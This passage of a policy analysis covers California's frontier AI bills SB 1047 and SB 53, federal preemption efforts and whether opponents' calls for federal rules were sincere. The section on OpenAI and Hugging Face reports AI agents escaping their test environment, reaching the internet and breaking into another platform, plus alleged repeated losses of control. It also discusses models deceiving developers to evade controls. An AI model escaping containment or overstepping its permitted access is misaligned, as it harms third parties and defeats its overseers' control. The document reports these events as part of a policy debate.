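In a letter of 15 August 2024, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Wiener called this "very odd" in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), and said it was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his state bills.

Four days later, two of the eight set out the federal argument in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly. Zoe Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Anna Eshoo was a member of the House's AI task force. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) noted that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, but wrote that states should defer to Congress on the issues SB 1047 covered. They thought the science of testing models was too immature for such a restrictive law. They also argued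 that if California limited the open release of a powerful model, a developer could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. In their view, federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would do more good, and only the federal government could negotiate with other countries.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" on KQED. Politico had linked her opposition to the possibility that Wiener would run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, a link she denied. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered the members of Congress on the sponsors' behalf in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi found it surprising that a Congress gridlocked over AI would try to obstruct a state. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren thanked him and said the issue belonged at the federal level, where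 "Congress and the Administration are both moving", according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), a release from the committee's Democrats.

SB 53 got a friendlier reception from California Democrats in Congress, The Hill noted when Newsom signed it. In the Times of San Diego report, Lofgren called it "less than perfect" but said many people in the industry considered it much better than New York's bill. Pelosi said it had moved much closer to what she and others wanted. Ted Lieu, who had helped lead a bipartisan effort to draft recommendations for federal AI legislation, welcomed the added transparency.

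The best explanation is in the letter of August 2024. In it, Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and that public reporting was a positive change. SB 53 consists largely of those three things. Democrats in Congress could also no longer point to a friendly administration working on the problem. That may have weakened their case for waiting, though neither Lofgren nor Pelosi mentioned it in the remarks Times of San Diego published.

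Both bills dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models, so an objection in principle to states regulating that subject would apply to SB 53 as much as to SB 1047. Lofgren's milder reaction to SB 53 suggests that she had objected mainly to SB 1047's provisions, and less to a state enacting them. After SB 1047 was vetoed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass nationally the provisions they said they supported, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Congress had not done so by the time California passed its own version.

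### Objections to acting first

Rozenshtein doubted that the dormant Commerce Clause blocks such laws, but he told Wiener that the decision seems to belong to Congress, because how a company builds its next frontier model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. Frazier added that some sponsors of such bills openly hoped for national effects. Wiener admitted that SB 53 has such effects, but answered that, to protect its residents, any state may set conditions on companies that do business there.

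That answers the legal question better than the democratic one, and Newsom advertised the law as a blueprint for others. The objection is less serious here because SB 53 imposes little on people in other states. It doesn't keep any model from them, and they can also read the published frameworks. Wiener agreed that 50 different sets of rules would not be ideal, and suggested that states work together to keep their laws consistent.

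A state law might also take pressure off Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) provides some evidence for this, reporting new calls for federal regulation after SB 1047 failed. But Congress passed no comparable law in the following year, so leaving the gap open did not work either. Wiener's own examples, California's privacy and net neutrality laws, are awkward for both sides, because people kept asking for federal versions after the state acted but Congress did not pass any.

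SB 53's supporters kept asking for federal regulation. In February 2026 Wiener said the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), from his campaign for Congress, proposed a federal AI safety regulator and a national requirement for the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

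The objection that disclosure alone may do little is harder to answer. Transformer judged that without audits the bill relied more on trust than on verification, because catching a company that broke its own rules would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that a company with no safety policy could comply by saying so, and that he expected public backlash to deter this. For large developers the law is stricter than Wiener described, but the main penalty for a weak framework is still a bad reputation, the soft incentive Amodei had warned about.

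Transformer pointed out that courts may also use published frameworks later to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development, which would restore a little of the liability that SB 53 left out. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make most Americans trust AI companies more, but thought SB 53 could be worth doing anyway. Newsom later signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote that bill, said in a release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

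## Was the federal argument sincere? What its supporters did next

An organization that sincerely wanted federal rules for frontier AI should have supported a federal standard with real duties, while one that wanted to delay regulation should have tried to remove state law without replacing it. Some opponents may honestly believe that AI needs no special rules, state or federal, and they would also ask Congress to block the states without offering a substitute. Such a request therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but it does suggest that federal rules weren't the goal.

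### What they asked Congress to do

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. On 9 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business groups told Senate leaders that they strongly supported it. Most of the signatories were state and local chambers of commerce, and the few national ones included the Meat Institute. No AI developer signed, and neither did CalChamber, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association or the Business Software Alliance.

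The groups wrote that a moratorium would give Congress time to "consider and, as necessary, adopt tailored regulations". They proposed no standard or deadline, and "as necessary" left Congress free to adopt nothing. Less than ten months earlier, the U.S. Chamber had told Newsom that SB 1047 would duplicate federal work. After Trump revoked the Biden order, the Chamber wanted a decade without state enforcement and named no federal safety program to fill the gap. Of the organizations that opposed California's bills, the Chamber has the record that looks most like delay, or opposition to regulation at any level.

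The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to a later letter to Congress from the watchdog group Check My Ads and more than 100 other organizations. On 11 August, Lehane asked Newsom to accept federal agreements in place of California's requirements. Ten days later, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation.

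In November, Trump and other supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill. Check My Ads, which opposed the proposal, called its language nearly identical to the moratorium, which had contained no federal standard. California Attorney General Rob Bonta urged congressional leaders to reject it and wrote that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). The bill's text, released on 7 December, left preemption out.

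Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House advisers to draft a national framework for Congress. States could therefore face lawsuits before any federal standard existed. The order could not repeal SB 53, and it put no safety duties on developers.

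A group of organizations then made a more moderate request in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), dated 28 January. They asked Congress to preempt only certain state laws, and only temporarily. They wrote that this was "not about leaving AI unregulated", since existing laws would still apply while Congress worked on a framework. But they did not say how long the pause should last or what the framework should require of frontier developers.

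In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of these proposals to include a real substitute for state laws. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, had four co-sponsors from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws on developing AI models for three years but leave laws on their use alone. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53. Fines could reach $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. The draft would also let CAISI write rules on audits, which SB 53 does not require.

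Safety and consumer groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the current minimum in state law into "a federal ceiling". The Check My Ads letter argued that developing a model could not be kept separate from using it, because developers do most of their safety work during training. Companies could therefore challenge almost any state AI law as a rule on development, and the cost of fighting them in court might deter a state from trying.

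Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 53, signed the letter, so the question of sincerity applies to supporters of state law too. Many of them had said they would prefer a national standard, and this draft was modeled partly on their own law. The signatories said they wanted a federal minimum that states could add to, which is consistent but differs from the single national rulebook that companies were asking for. They also complained that the draft would not force any company to make its product safe, though SB 53 doesn't do that either.

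Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft would also override state laws.

### Reactions to the narrower bill

The Legislature's concessions on SB 53 provide another, less decisive test. If an organization softened as the bill shrank, its real objection was probably to the bill's contents, not to state regulation itself. Sincere believers in federal rules and opponents trying to delay regulation would both keep resisting any state law, however mild, so continued opposition doesn't distinguish between them.

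CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet softened their position on SB 53 but kept asking for amendments after winning most of what they wanted, which looks like ordinary bargaining. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, but it later backed New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws, which have stronger requirements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that objected to state rules in principle would not have backed those laws.

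In its August 2025 letter, the Business Software Alliance opposed SB 53's audits partly because the field lacked professional standards like those in accounting. In 2026 the Legislature passed two bills that begin to supply such standards, which gave the group an unusually clear chance to show what it wanted. Newsom signed both on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law. Neither law restores the audits that the Legislature cut from SB 53.

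The alliance opposed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports its argument that they would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. That is consistent with a sincere preference for national standards, but the alliance had earlier opposed audits because there were no standards, and it was now opposing a state's attempt to write some. OpenAI, a member of the alliance in 2025, supported both bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

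### New York and the patchwork

If the opponents' main worry was a patchwork of conflicting laws, their demand for preemption should have eased as the states' laws converged. New York's RAISE Act was the obvious test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban, adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

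Some differences remained. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created its own oversight office. Illinois then added a third frontier law, SB 315. But these are differences in strictness, so a company can usually comply with every state's law by following the strictest rule.

The January 2026 coalition warned of "growing regulatory fragmentation", even though New York had moved towards California's approach a month earlier. But the coalition was concerned with hundreds of AI bills on all subjects. The patchwork argument is stronger for AI law as a whole than for the few laws on catastrophic risk, which one state after another modeled on SB 53.

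### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover it. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

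The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident". The Business Software Alliance's August 2025 letter quoted the definition then in the bill, and the California Legislature changed it before passing the bill the next month.

| Event | Bill in August 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
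| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaches a danger threshold in the developer's own safety protocol | Reportable | Removed |

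OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported a death or an injury, so the signed law's rule on loss of control did not apply. The August text would probably have required a report within 15 days, because property damage was enough to trigger one. However, a company could argue that intruders who copy data and force a cleanup have not damaged or destroyed property.

The signed law's rule on deception is the hardest one to judge. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls, but they could have done so without deceiving OpenAI, and the state would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that a cyberattack carried out by agents without human direction did reveal such a risk. But the wording does not clearly require a report, so a company would have had an easy excuse not to file one.

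In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability. The August 2025 text of SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report this to the state if the threshold was in its published protocol and a model had reached it for the first time. The signed law left out this rule. It requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, but reaching the threshold does not itself trigger a report.

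OpenAI belonged to the Business Software Alliance, which had called the earlier definition vague and warned that companies would report too much. The alliance did not single out the property damage clause that would have covered the incident, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI's lobbyists removed it. But the Legislature narrowed the definition along with the rest of the bill to satisfy opponents, and within a year one of them was asking for more.

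OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, even if nobody was hurt. It also wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The signed law already applied to incidents involving unreleased models, and its reporting form must ask whether an incident arose from internal use. The law's requirement of death or injury was the larger obstacle to covering the conduct OpenAI described.

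OpenAI may have made the request because it had learned from the incident, and it may also have wanted to repair its reputation. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave the cynical reading, that the company could advertise how good its models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, was skeptical of the company's account of its past support for the law, but he welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

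OpenAI may instead have wanted an advantage over rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. But SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, so most startups would be exempt if the amendments kept that threshold. A more likely target is a large rival that has spent less on containment. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost", and a legal requirement would force its rivals to spend money on safeguards too.

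The timing slightly favors the reputational explanation. OpenAI made its request eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure. The legislative session was in its last days, and Politico doubted that there was time to act on the request. A company risks little by asking for a law that probably won't pass. But OpenAI also supported the auditing bills, which did pass.

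Later events make the learning explanation harder to accept. On 16 November Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued OpenAI over the attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Companies facing a lawsuit often resist subpoenas on their lawyers' advice. But if the allegations are true, OpenAI was asking the state to require more oversight while resisting the oversight it already faced.

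OpenAI also changed its position. In the summer of 2025 it lobbied Washington to block state rules. It now describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become the national standard. Lehane still wants a national law, but with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and he does not expect one before early 2027. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits fairly well with the view that the federal argument was meant to delay regulation. Its later conduct fits better with a sincere wish for federal rules, though it changed course only after states had passed their laws and its own agents had caused a scandal.

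### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 but said it preferred federal rules. It repeated that preference in June 2026, when it told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

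The draft does offer a substitute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers and their models periodically, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 neither requires evaluations nor lets the government block models. Anthropic therefore passes the test that the U.S. Chamber failed, and it publicly stated its condition for preemption before the draft leaked.

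The draft may not meet that condition. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no license, and the companies they assess could pay them, so they might compete to offer the least demanding assessment. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The department could not set standards for evaluators or update the rules as AI changed. Hashim did think the draft's rules on company security and on failures to contain a model were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

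The preemption clause went further than the FRONTIER Act's, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin said this would probably make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order restricting a frontier model. In California's suit against OpenAI, filed a month later, Bonta is asking a state court for an injunction under general laws that predate modern AI. A clause like this might limit what a court could order in such a case.

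Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The company had some reason to worry, as a "capricious" executive branch had already targeted it, according to Hashim. But even a company that sincerely wants a federal law right away can gain from a weak one that removes stronger state laws and prevents new ones. Wiener had warned of such a "watered-down" federal standard.

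### The position in December 2026

Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Unlike developers' duties under SB 53, the reviews are voluntary.

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI brought a prominent court challenge to a California AI disclosure law other than SB 53, one that requires developers to describe their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets. That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

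There has been little visible enforcement of SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the title page of his complaint cited California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Yet he accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies, and SB 53 prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or violating their published frameworks.
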